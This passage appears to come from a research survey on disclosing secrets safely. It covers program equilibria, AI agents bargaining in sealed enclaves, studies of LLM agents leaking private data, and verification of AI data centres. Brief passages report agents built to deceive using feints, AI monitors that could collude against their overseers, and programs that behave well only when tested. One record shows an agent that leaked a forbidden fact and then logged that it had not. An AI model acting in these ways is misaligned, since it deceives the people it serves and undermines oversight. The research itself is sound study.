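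The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when, which made it an intermediary between them and everyone else. But the NSA gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American networks, so it could benefit from a flaw in codes that other countries still use. There is no public evidence that it has exploited these weaknesses. Whitehouse said that he did not expect criminals to be able to use them, and that the threat would remain "the domain of national security". That may reassure people with bank accounts, but it is less reassuring to governments that the NSA spies on.

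## Programs that disclose only to those who will not exploit it

An intermediary who learns a secret may misuse it, so two parties might prefer to make binding commitments directly to each other. Country 2 would admit inspectors if country 1 had already given up the option of striking the weak point. Country 1 might give up that option in return for an accurate look at country 2's army. But each promise depends on the other, and if each country waits for the other to go first, neither will promise anything. In theory, programs that read each other's code can avoid this deadlock.

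### Cooperation between identical programs

In *49* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld describes a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two strangers each choose between taking $1 for themselves and giving the other $3. Whatever the other does, each is a dollar better off taking the $1, so both take it and end up with $1 each, though each would have had $3 if both had given. Game theorists call giving "cooperating" and taking "defecting".

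Now suppose each player writes a program to make the choice, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing. Both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The programs match, so each player gets $3. If one player submits any other program, the opponent's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most $1. Neither can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea, which Moshe Tennenholtz developed formally in 2004, to a 1988 paper by Howard.

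Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, a result that identifies every outcome an equilibrium can produce. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes it as showing that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach, as long as each player does at least as well as it would if the others tried to hurt it as much as they could.

But exact matching is fragile. If one programmer leaves an extra space, or words the same rule differently, as "if the programs differ, defect, and otherwise cooperate", the two programs no longer match and both defect. Programmers who work separately are unlikely to write identical code unless they agree on the text in advance.

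### Programs that test what the other does

One remedy is for a program to search for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and to cooperate if it finds one. Two such programs will cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof about the other before it can act. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem.

A program's default action, when it cannot prove what the other will do, can determine whether it is exploited. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate meets one that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect. Whatever limit they share on proof length, the first defects and the second cooperates, so the second is exploited.

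Proofs work for short programs, but Cooper and colleagues warn that if the other program is a large neural network, it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what it will do.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. If ε were zero, two such programs would simulate each other forever. With ε = 0.01, the chain ends after about 100 runs on average, when one program cooperates without looking. Each earlier program in the chain then copies that move, so both programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

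A program that always defects would earn $1.03 on average against this one ($1 from defecting plus a 1% chance of $3), but it would earn $3 by cooperating. Differences in spacing and wording between the two programs' code no longer matter, and the programs need not use the same method. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that programs that simulate their opponent can cooperate with programs that search for proofs.

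With three players, each program has to simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, and occasional unconditional cooperation no longer stops the number of simulations from growing. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving every program the same random numbers, so that all the branches stop at the same depth. They also show that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem.

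### Commitment devices with a disclosure rule

In all these games, the players know everything about each other except what they will do. DiGiovanni and Clifton add private information. Each player learns its own secret and then submits a commitment device, which contains two rules:

- The response function takes the other players' devices and a shared random signal, and returns the player's action. The action can also depend on whatever the others have disclosed.
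- The disclosure function takes the other players' devices and returns a yes or a no for each of those players. A yes reveals the secret to that player in verifiable form, and a no reveals nothing.

Their folk theorem is that an equilibrium can produce an outcome if and only if the outcome is feasible and "interim individually rational". An outcome is feasible if some plan of action, which may depend on everyone's secrets, would bring it about. It is interim individually rational if each player, knowing only its own secret, expects at least as much as it could get if the others told it nothing and punished it as hard as they could.

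Françoise Forges's earlier theorem for devices that cannot disclose also requires a third condition, that no player could gain by lying about its secret. That condition made it impossible to guarantee every worthwhile patent sale. It is not needed when devices can disclose, so a buyer and seller who can prove their figures could complete every such sale without an intermediary.

The proof relies on a device that all the players have settled on beforehand. It works as follows:

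1. If every player submits the agreed device, they all disclose to one another and carry out the agreed plan.
2. If one player submits something else, the others still disclose to one another but tell that player nothing, and they switch to punishing it.
3. The punishers know each other's secrets, so they can coordinate. The cheat has to respond without knowing those secrets. By the second condition of the theorem, it can then expect no more than the agreed plan would have given it.

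Each device checks which devices the others submitted, not what those devices will do, so the checks don't loop endlessly. Weak and strong countries submit the same device, so submitting it doesn't reveal whether a country is weak or strong.

A program must keep its player's secret from anyone who will not disclose in return. Peters and Szentes (2012) studied devices that punish such players but disclose unconditionally, so a player who withholds still learns the punisher's secret and can choose the best reply to it. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that this leaves the punisher exploitable and reduces the range of outcomes that an equilibrium can produce.

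### The weak point revisited

In the weak-point example, suppose the agreed plan is to split the territory 0.7 to 0.3 in favour of whichever side is stronger, with no strike. Country 1's device binds it to this plan. Country 2's device admits inspectors if country 1 has submitted the agreed device, and otherwise keeps them out and fights.

| Country 2's army | Country 1: war | Country 1: deal | Country 2: war | Country 2: deal |
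|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Strong | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Each side gets 0.1 more than it would from war, which is half of what the fighting would have destroyed. The strong country that kept inspectors out in the original example can now let them in.

Country 1 could cheat by submitting a device that leaves it free to strike. It thinks country 2 is strong with probability 0.25, so it expects 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6 from the deal. If it cheats, country 2 discloses nothing and fights, and country 1 expects 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is less than it expects from the deal.

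Unconditional disclosure would reverse this result. Country 2 would still fight, but country 1 would know where the weak point was, and striking it would add 0.15. Country 1 would then expect 0.65 from cheating, more than the 0.6 it gets from the deal.

### A version that does not need identical code

The devices in the theorem have the same defect as Tennenholtz's programs. They cooperate only with the exact devices the players agreed on. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapt Oesterheld's program. In their version, cooperating means disclosing the secret and carrying out the agreed plan.

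To choose an action, the program runs the other programs to find out whether each would disclose. If any would not, it punishes. If all would, it runs them again to find out whether they would follow the plan, and follows it only if they all would.

The program discloses to everyone if all the other players would disclose and follow the plan. If someone has cheated, it discloses only to players who disclose to it and are also punishing the cheater, so that the punishers can coordinate.

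Each of these checks starts further checks inside the programs being run. To end this chain, the players draw a shared random number at each level. When the number is below ε, the program discloses without checking and follows the plan without checking what the others would do. But it can't follow a plan that depends on the others' secrets unless they disclose them, so it still has to confirm that they would. It sometimes does this by running a shortened version of their disclosure rules, which stops as soon as it calls another program.

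Because the random numbers are shared, all copies of the program skip the same checks at the same time. Two low numbers in a row end the whole process. The program gets no information about which level it is on, since a dishonest program could use it to behave well in simulations and cheat in the real run.

The result is only approximately an equilibrium. A player who switches to another program can expect to gain at most

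u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

where u is the largest payoff anyone can get in the game. With ε = 0.01 and u = 1, this is about 0.02. The first two levels both avoid the unconditional step with probability 0.99², or about 98%, and in that case the others punish a cheat. The possible gain comes from the remaining 2%.

| ε | Most a cheat can expect to gain, if u = 1 | Average number of levels before two low numbers in a row |
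|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 10,100 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | About 1 million |

Accepting this small risk lets the program finish running and still cooperate with any program that gives the right answers, however that program is written. Reducing the risk tenfold makes the average wait about a hundred times longer. The number of calls also grows exponentially with depth, so a practical version would have to avoid repeating identical calls. The shortened check occasionally leads the program to punish a partner that would have cooperated.

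The bound is an upper limit, and a cheat may gain nothing. In the weak-point example, country 1 loses an average of 0.1 from punishment, so a 2% chance of escaping it does not make cheating worthwhile.

But the theorem limits only the cheat's gain, not the victim's loss. With ε = 0.01, the program reveals the secret without checking the other program, even a hostile one, in about one encounter in 100. That risk may be acceptable for a single deal, but a rival who could keep breaking off and retrying, for 100 encounters in all, would have a 63% chance of learning the secret.

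### Showing the code without giving away the secret

All of this assumes that the players can read each other's programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that a program's code may contain the secret it is supposed to protect, so another player could read the secret in the code without disclosing anything in return.

One solution they suggest is for an agent to keep its strategy and its private information in separate modules and show only the strategy. A neural network without separate modules could not do this.

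The other suggestion is a sealed box. Each AI agent puts a copy of itself inside, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. They work out what each commitment device would do and report only the resulting actions and disclosures to the original agents. If a copy tries to send out information that another agent's device has withheld, the box deletes everything inside it. The box makes no decisions, so DiGiovanni and Clifton don't count it as a mediator. The agents must still trust whoever built it, as they would with a secure enclave.

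In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) object that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical. In their alternative, each agent proposes its own next action, sees the others' proposals and then decides whether to commit. The proposals become binding if every agent commits; otherwise, all the agents act freely. The agents learn by trial and error what to propose and when to commit, and never have to reveal how they decide.

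This avoids exposing code, but it solves an easier problem. Zhu and colleagues' agents all see the same situation, so none has a hidden strength to prove. A strong country 2 could propose a 0.7 share under these rules, but the proposal would give country 1 no more reason to believe that country 2 was strong.

### Whether the program shown is the one running

A country could show its rival a peaceful program and run a different one. DiGiovanni and Clifton list this as an obstacle to using their method. Duclaux and colleagues consider the case where both players can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes whatever action they like. They prove that if players don't choose their programs at random, the only stable outcomes are the ones that are stable in the original game without programs, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

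Testing a program without seeing its code doesn't fully establish that it won't exploit a disclosure, because the owner can substitute one that behaves well on the test cases and differently elsewhere. Testing deters cheating only if the program can't detect when it is being tested. Attestation from an enclave is stronger evidence, as long as the owner can't break the hardware.

Programs can cooperate with only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas among eight programs that received only a hint about which of the others they faced. When programs had to be 80% confident before cooperating, hints that removed 47% of the uncertainty produced only defection. At 48%, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

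Those thresholds come from eight short programs and one game, so we can't infer from them how much two governments or two AI companies would have to reveal. The cooperation may also be unwelcome. Duclaux and colleagues mainly worry about AI systems assigned to check on each other, which could use the same transparency to collude against the people relying on them.

### Agreeing on the deal

The folk theorem permits many outcomes, some of them bad. Oesterheld told Filan that this gives him "very mixed feelings" about such results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, one player can end up always cooperating while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, because the second player's program will defect unless the first accepts those terms.

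The weak-point example has the same problem. Country 1 expects 0.6 from the 0.7 to 0.3 split. Without devices, it could make its low offer of 0.2 and expect 0.65, since a weak country 2 would accept. It accepts the split only because country 2's device would respond to a low offer with war, even if country 2 were weak.

Country 1 would prefer a plan that gives country 2 a share of 0.2 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. Country 1 would then expect 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.675, and country 2 would do at least as well as it would without the devices. But a weak country 2 would rather have 0.3. If each side submits a program built around its own preferred plan, each program will detect that the other follows a different plan, and both will punish. The two countries could then fight even though each was willing to disclose and to refrain from a strike.

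DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that the players need to coordinate on a plan or be flexible about which one they accept. Developers may also have to coordinate on the technology, because AI agents trained separately may be unable to understand each other's commitments. Oesterheld's approach removes the need for identical code, but the two sides still have to negotiate the terms.

### What language models do with each other's code

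Language models can now read and write such programs, so researchers have begun to test how the models behave. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first checked whether models understand strategic code. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed the comments and strategy names, and 84% when they had also scrambled every other name in the code. Models made more mistakes on programs that used random numbers.

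Whether 84% accuracy is good enough depends on how many rivals are hostile. In the weak-point example, a strong country 2 gains 0.1 by disclosing to an honest rival and loses 0.3 by disclosing to one that strikes, so it gains on average if fewer than a quarter of the rivals it discloses to are hostile. Suppose it misjudged 16% of each kind. If half of all rivals were hostile, 16% of its disclosures would go to hostile ones, and it would still gain on average. If four in five were hostile, the figure would be 43%, and it would lose on average. Newer models are probably more accurate, but the programs in this test were not written to deceive a reader, whereas a hostile rival's program would be.

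Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 play against each other. In each of ten rounds, each agent wrote a program to play a short game after seeing its opponent's program from the previous round. The programs could also read each other's current code as they ran. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

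The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. They tried to exploit others most often and were the only type to make frequent use of feints, code designed mainly to mislead. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences and lost only moderately when they met the other two types.

The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less after that. The agents still reacted to each other, but increasingly by rewriting their programs between rounds. Another language model classified only 9.9% of the later programs as having no link to the opponent's previous one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents dropped the code-reading parts and settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which need only the history of play. Two parties negotiating a single deal would have no such history.

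Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the scores to simulate which types of agent would spread if successful ones became more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. Full access to code therefore did not guarantee that cooperation would win.

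Later work has tried to make reading code more practical. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of each other's programs, which avoids the need for exact proofs. Duclaux and colleagues instead used AI agents to help produce exact proofs. Agents built on Anthropic's models wrote most of about 159,000 lines of formal mathematics in roughly two months, and a proof checker verified the results. The programs in those proofs are a few lines long, and Duclaux and colleagues say much work remains before the theory can cover large neural networks.

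None of these experiments gave an agent a secret that its opponent could exploit. They tested whether models can read and respond to code, which conditional disclosure requires, but not whether a model would hide a weakness from a program that only appeared safe.

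## AI agents that negotiate in a sealed environment

A party selling an idea has much the same problem as country 2, because the buyer can use whatever the seller shows him. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer can't tell what information is worth until he knows it, and by then he has no need to pay for it. Economists call this Arrow's paradox. A seller who foresees it shows nothing, and a sale that would have helped both of them never happens.

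Stephenson and colleagues illustrate the problem with John Harrison, the eighteenth-century English clockmaker who built a clock accurate enough to find longitude at sea. After he showed officials how it worked, they kept changing the conditions for the reward he was seeking, and he waited decades for the money. Stephenson and colleagues also cite research on 1,600 start-ups looking for funding, which found that many investments never happen because the founder fears being imitated.

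The law only partly protects people who disclose their ideas. A patent requires the inventor to publish the idea, and competitors can then design around it. Under a non-disclosure agreement, the injured party still has to notice the misuse, prove it and sue. *Raziel* (2018) proposed a cryptographic remedy, in which the buyer values the information by running calculations on it without seeing it. But the buyer has to know which calculations to ask for, and so risks buying the wrong thing.

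### A negotiation that ends in payment or deletion

Stephenson and colleagues propose what they call an NDAI agreement, in which AI agents do the looking and the bargaining:

1. The seller gives her agent the idea, and the buyer gives his agent a budget.
2. Both agents run inside a secure enclave, where neither owner can watch them.
3. The seller's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent, and the two bargain over a price.
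4. If both accept, the enclave releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either refuses, or time runs out, the enclave deletes the session.

The buyer's agent can therefore examine everything but can't take anything away. Disclosure depends on a deal, as it did for the programs that read each other's code. Here, though, the seller relies on deletion and doesn't have to predict what the buyer's agent would do.

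Suppose an idea is worth 0.8 with the buyer's investment, and the seller could make half of that, 0.4, on her own. Without an enclave, she shows the buyer nothing, so she gets 0.4 and the buyer gets nothing. With an enclave, a deal adds 0.4. The model uses a standard rule called Nash bargaining, which here splits the added value equally, so the buyer pays 0.6 and keeps 0.2. In general, if the seller could get a fraction α of the value alone, her share of the whole is (1 + α)/2, which is 75% when α is 0.5.

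The model assumes that the buyer's agent can judge the idea and that the seller can't exaggerate it. This is reasonable for software, which the agent can run inside the enclave, but less so for a clock that somebody has to test at sea, or for an army.

Negotiating in a sealed environment also assumes that well-informed agents will find the good deal. In *Who Should Know What?* (2026), bargaining language models received different amounts of information about each other's preferences, values and costs, and more information did not always lead to better outcomes.

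### How valuable a secret can safely be

Enclaves can be broken, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several enclaves, each run by a different provider. Nobody can then reconstruct the secret from fewer than a set number of pieces. But the enclaves have to compute jointly on their pieces, which can be very slow.

The remaining danger is that k providers conspire. If the secret is worth ω, each conspirator's share is ω/k. Let p be the chance that a break-in at one enclave comes to light, and C the penalty for a provider that is caught. If each break-in is equally likely to come to light whatever happens to the others, all k go unnoticed with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Conspiring doesn't pay as long as

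(1 − p)ᵏ × ω/k ≤ [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] × C

which puts a limit on the secret's value:

ω ≤ kC × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / (1 − p)ᵏ

With a detection chance of 0.5% and a penalty of $7.5 billion, the limit is about $340 million for three enclaves and about $38 million for one.

Stephenson and colleagues get roughly $1 billion from the same inputs. They assume that a conspiracy is easier to notice than three separate break-ins, which triples the answer. Their calculation uses k² as the exponent, so the chance of detection rises from 1.5% to 4.4%.

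The penalty for stealing is also a guess. It is calculated by taking a forecast of $15 billion a year in revenue for enclave services, estimating the present value of the profits, and dividing by five providers. The calculation assumes that a provider caught stealing loses its whole share. That loss might deter a cloud company, but a government that breaks into an enclave has no enclave business to lose. If all the providers use the same maker's chips, one flaw could open every enclave.

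A seller whose idea is worth more than the limit can still disclose part of it. Suppose the enclaves in the example are safe only for secrets worth up to 0.5, and her idea is worth 0.8. She discloses a part worth 0.5, sells it for 0.375, and develops the remaining 0.3 on her own, which earns her half its value.

| | Seller gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| No enclave | 0.4 | 0 |
| Enclaves safe for the whole idea | 0.6 | 0.2 |
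| Enclaves safe only up to 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.125 |

This works for an idea that can be divided into parts, such as a collection of formulas, but a single insight may be worth nothing until the buyer has all of it.

### What a budget cap does about mistakes

In the model, the buyer's agent aims for the correct price but misses by a random amount, too low as often as too high. The seller's agent refuses an offer that is too low, and the deal is lost. It accepts an offer that is too high, and the buyer overpays, though the budget limits the price. The buyer can set the budget at the price of the best possible idea, since he would never need to pay more than that.

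Stephenson and colleagues calculate this for a seller who gets 60% of the value of an idea worth between 0 and 1. Without a cap, the buyer stops gaining on average once errors can be as large as 0.4. A cap raises that limit to 0.6, the price of the most valuable idea.

The cap helps a seller much less when she has a stronger position. If her share is 75%, as in the example above, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.25 without the cap and about 0.29 with it. Half of all deals also fail, no matter how small the errors are, because the seller's agent rejects anything below the correct price. A more flexible agent would complete many of those deals, since the seller is better off with any price above 0.4, but the buyer's agent could then exploit that flexibility.

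Random errors are easier to handle than errors that consistently favor the seller. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that errors might grow with the complexity of the invention. The seller also has an incentive to make her idea look better than it is, and the resulting errors would all cost the buyer money. The budget would still limit his loss on any one deal.

### Why it can pay to forget

*Conditional Recall*, by Christoph Schlegel and Xinyuan Sun, treats deletion itself as a commitment device. They imagine that you could take a pill to erase chosen memories, and that other people could see you take it. No such pill exists for humans, but an AI agent in an enclave could do the equivalent.

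In one example, a spy wants to sell a list of names to the KGB. The KGB pays first, through an intermediary, and holds the spy while it checks the list. If it doesn't want the list, it can have its money back, but only after taking the amnesia pill. The buyer can therefore inspect the list, and the seller loses nothing if the sale falls through.

Forgetting can also help the party that forgets. Suppose a shopkeeper sees the same customer two days in a row. The customer values the product at the same amount each day, somewhere between $0 and $10, but the shopkeeper doesn't know the amount. If she remembers the first day, her best plan is to charge $3 that day, then $6 on the second day if he bought and $3 again if he didn't. The customer expects this, so he buys on the first day only if the product is worth at least $6 to him. She earns a total of $4.50 on average over the two days.

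If the seller forgets who bought, she charges $5 on both days. Half of all customers buy twice, so she averages $5 per customer over the two days. She earns more than if she remembered, because customers no longer have a reason to hide what they would pay.

The same ability can be used against the other party. In another example, a carpet seller and a customer each pretend to be stubborn and wait for the other to give in. If the seller can see that the customer keeps forgetting how long they have been haggling, waiting him out is pointless. In the equilibrium that Schlegel and Sun describe, the seller gives in. So a party invited to negotiate with a forgetful agent should ask exactly what the agent will forget.

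Other researchers have applied the idea to more ordinary transactions. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that screens patients, who might share their medical history only if the system deletes the records of anyone it finds unsuitable. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) describes a simulated market in which buyers' agents could inspect information before paying for it and then forget it. Inspection led to better results, but the models' biases made some of their choices irrational.

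All of this depends on nobody keeping a copy, so a promise to forget is only as good as the enclave that enforces it.

### How agents respond to evidence of an enclave

An NDAI sale also requires the seller's agent to be willing to reveal the idea. The agent can't inspect the machine it runs on and has only text to go on, including whatever its tools report. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how that text affects what an agent reveals.

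Ten language models each played the seller's agent for ten inventions, replying to a question from a buyer's agent. With four conditions and five runs of each combination, the experiment had 2,000 runs. In two of the conditions, the seller's agent had a tool that reported whether the enclave's attestation had passed. Another model scored each reply from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed everything).

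| Condition | All ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enclave claimed | 0.303 | 0.184 | 0.185 | 0.294 |
| Enclave claimed, no check | 0.445 | 0.237 | 0.211 | 0.569 |
| Enclave claimed, check passes | 0.468 | 0.640 | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| Enclave claimed, check fails | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.126 | 0.010 |

Just claiming there was an enclave raised disclosure by almost half, which is worrying because anyone can make that claim. A passing check added very little on average, but seven models revealed more and three revealed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than doubled its disclosure, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each cut theirs by about 71%. All ten models disclosed less after a failing check than after the claim alone.

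Bottazzi and Park conclude that models reliably pick up signs of danger but can't reliably verify safety. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to judge because there was no real enclave and the tool's answer was made up. They chose this set-up to save money and time. They also point out that in a real sealed negotiation, nobody outside could read the replies to score them.

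An agent's doubt about a tool that reports a pass may be reasonable, since a dishonest host could fake the report. The agent might also disclose little in its first reply for ordinary bargaining reasons, whereas Bottazzi and Park interpret low disclosure as a sign that it doesn't feel secure.

A seller could avoid much of the problem by checking the attestation herself before handing over the idea, and then telling her agent to disclose it. The experiment varied the evidence but not the owner's instructions, so it doesn't show how well that would work. The ten models are also older than the best ones now available.

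Bottazzi and Park came to this question after a disappointing trial with Diplomacy, a board game in which players make alliances and often betray them. The secrets were the players' intended moves. Bottazzi and Park expected language models to form more alliances if a failed negotiation left no trace. Instead, the models formed fewer and weaker alliances, sent fewer messages and played more selfishly. Bottazzi and Park suspect that the models didn't recognise the protection they had, but the trial didn't test this against other explanations.

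### Agents that reveal more than the task needs

Agents outside enclaves often disclose more than they need to. *AGENTDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested web-browsing agents on 246 everyday tasks, such as writing a forum post or commenting on a colleague's code. Each task came with a conversation or notes containing some private facts it didn't require. In one case the agent only had to approve a code change, but its comment also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence.

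Agents built on GPT and Llama models leaked sensitive information in 12% to 46% of the tasks, and one built on Claude did so in about 10%, even though nobody was trying to trick them. The leaks came mostly in tasks that required a lot of writing. A prompt explaining what counts as sensitive, with worked examples, cut GPT-4o's leakage from 36% to 8.5%, while the share of tasks it completed fell from 45.5% to 41.5%.

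Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models directly whether it would be acceptable to share the private facts, and concluded that the models' answers make them look more careful than they are. That is true of GPT-4o, which scored 91.5% when asked but avoided leaks in only 64% of the tasks. However, the paper's comparison appears to use task-completion scores instead of privacy scores. The privacy scores in the main results show that the two Llama models were more careful in practice than their answers suggested.

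The models in that study date from 2024. In June 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea jointly published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues. The institutes tested three unnamed models on 12 office and customer-service tasks. Each institute built its own version of the test and ran every task ten times per model. Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute.

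The agents met at least 80% of the individual safety requirements in every set of results, so most failures were partial. But one lapse can be enough to reveal a secret, and agents that did their job well could still be unsafe. In one task, a customer pressed the agent for details about a supplier that it was not allowed to share. In Singapore's runs, two of the models met every requirement for handling the enquiry correctly, but neither had a fully safe run. The third model was fully safe in all 60 of its runs on Singapore's six tasks, so such leaks are not inevitable.

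An agent could know the rule and still break it. In a refund case, one agent noted that it must not tell the customer about an internal risk rating, told the customer anyway, and then recorded that it had not.

Newer models still leak private information. *AgentCIScope* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, completed 97.1% of its tasks but leaked such information in 32.5% of them on the first attempt. The figure rose to 46.0% over repeated attempts, which matters if a negotiating partner can break off talks and start again.

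*AgentPrivArena* (2026) reports leak rates from 33.4% for GPT-5.4 to 58.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Asking the agents to protect privacy lowered the average only from 46.8% to 43.0%, a much smaller effect than that of the prompt with worked examples on GPT-4o. Auditing the agents as they worked lowered the average much further, to 17.8% under the most effective of three standards. The agents stayed about as helpful overall, although in one task the audit removed so much that the message no longer answered anything.

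Protecting private information seems to be hard for agents when they negotiate. In *MAGPIE* (2025), agents bargained while holding private facts, and telling them explicitly which facts to protect reduced leakage by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes failures in which an agent makes a legitimate request and supports it with a fact the other side never asked for.

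An enclave would make some of these slips harmless. If the seller's agent explains too much of the idea and the talks fail, the enclave deletes the explanation. But the buyer's agent can still use what it hears during the talks. In the earlier example, the seller's agent might accidentally reveal that the seller would take anything above 0.4. A buyer's agent that bargains hard could then offer 0.41, and the seller would gain only 0.01 instead of the 0.2 she should have gained.

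*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) measured this sort of loss by adding one revealing sentence to otherwise similar negotiations. When both versions ended in a deal, the sentence lowered the agent's gain by about 0.3 on a normalised scale. Across all negotiations, it reduced the share that reached a deal by 11 to 18 percentage points. A software guard on binding steps stopped nearly all the agreements that the agents had no authority to make, but it had no effect on disclosure because it didn't read their messages. A budget cap doesn't prevent disclosure either, because it only limits what an agent can pay.

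## Checking AI data centres across borders

The agents in those tests gave away a fact or two per conversation. A government that let a rival monitor its AI data centres would risk revealing much more, such as how much computing power it has and what its armed forces use it for. Researchers have designed several ways to limit that exposure, but much of the equipment doesn't exist yet.

Daley proposes a test case for these designs, in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any AI training run that uses more than an agreed amount of computation. Neither would have to stop developing AI. National law would require AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters (groups of chips that work together) to keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run jointly by the two governments would compare those records with lists of each country's chips. If something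 looked wrong, the secretariat could ask for managed access, the kind of limited inspection that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

Under this agreement, each government would get a warning of what the other was about to train. Daley thinks both might want that if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become permanent. A country that thought it was about to win the race outright would have little reason to announce its plans.

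### What a monitor would need to see

Large training runs are generally harder for a country to hide than small ones. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 chips would reach that threshold in about 29 days, and one of 10,000 would take more than nine months. A run of that size is fairly visible because it needs a lot of electricity and specialised equipment.

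But an outsider who can see a data centre still can't tell what it is being used for. The same cluster can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run work for an intelligence agency. To find out which, a monitor might ask for the kinds of information Daley lists, but each would also reveal something else.

| What the monitor would check | What it would show about compliance | What else it could reveal |
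|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and where they are | How much computing power is available for an undeclared run | How quickly the country could mobilise computing power in a crisis |
| How the chips are connected | Whether they could work together on one large run | Bottlenecks in the country's computing |
| How busy the chips are | Whether their use matches the declared runs | How often a company runs experiments, and how often its equipment fails |
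| Network traffic | Whether the site is taking part in a larger run elsewhere | Which sites do military or intelligence work |
| The training work itself | Whether the declaration is accurate | How the company trains its models |

A rival that knew these secrets could copy the training methods. It could also use the bottlenecks to decide which supplies to cut off, or which sites to attack in a war. If it learned that the other country was further behind than claimed, it could demand better terms in the next negotiation.

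Even summaries can reveal a lot. A rival could combine a series of chip-use totals with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers to estimate when a company will finish its next model.

### Counting chips and accounting for their time

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to find a country's AI chips and check what it does with them. It proposes tracking the chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. The table shows five of the methods it discusses.

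| Method | What is recorded, and who holds it | What both sides must trust | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Inspectors count the chips, and cameras show whether any leave | The inspectors, the cameras and the list of sites | Could start immediately, if the host allows access |
| Chips that report their location | Servers around the world measure how quickly each chip replies | The chip, and the secret key it uses to identify itself | Probably needs chips with better protection against tampering |
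| Accounting for chip time | The operator keeps a register of all its work, and a shared data centre reruns samples | The shared data centre | Needs a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order" |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Inspectors confirm the speed of the connections but don't see the code | The networking equipment and the physical monitoring | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
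| A secure processor beside each AI chip | The processor saves snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the declared work | The processor and its tamper-proof case | One version could be ready for existing chips in less than two years |

The location check works because a reply can't travel faster than light. If a server gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow this down, but the verifier still learns only roughly where the chip is. If someone extracts the chip's secret key, another device can answer in its place.

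Accounting for chip time means showing that an operator has too few unexplained hours for a forbidden run. In the example above, 29 days is about 8% of a year, so a verifier who could explain 92% of the cluster's time would still have missed enough for one hidden run. If a country had ten such clusters and could spread a run across them, it would need to hide less than 1% of each cluster's time. The verifier so has to add up the unexplained time across the whole country, and advances in spreading training over many sites make this harder.

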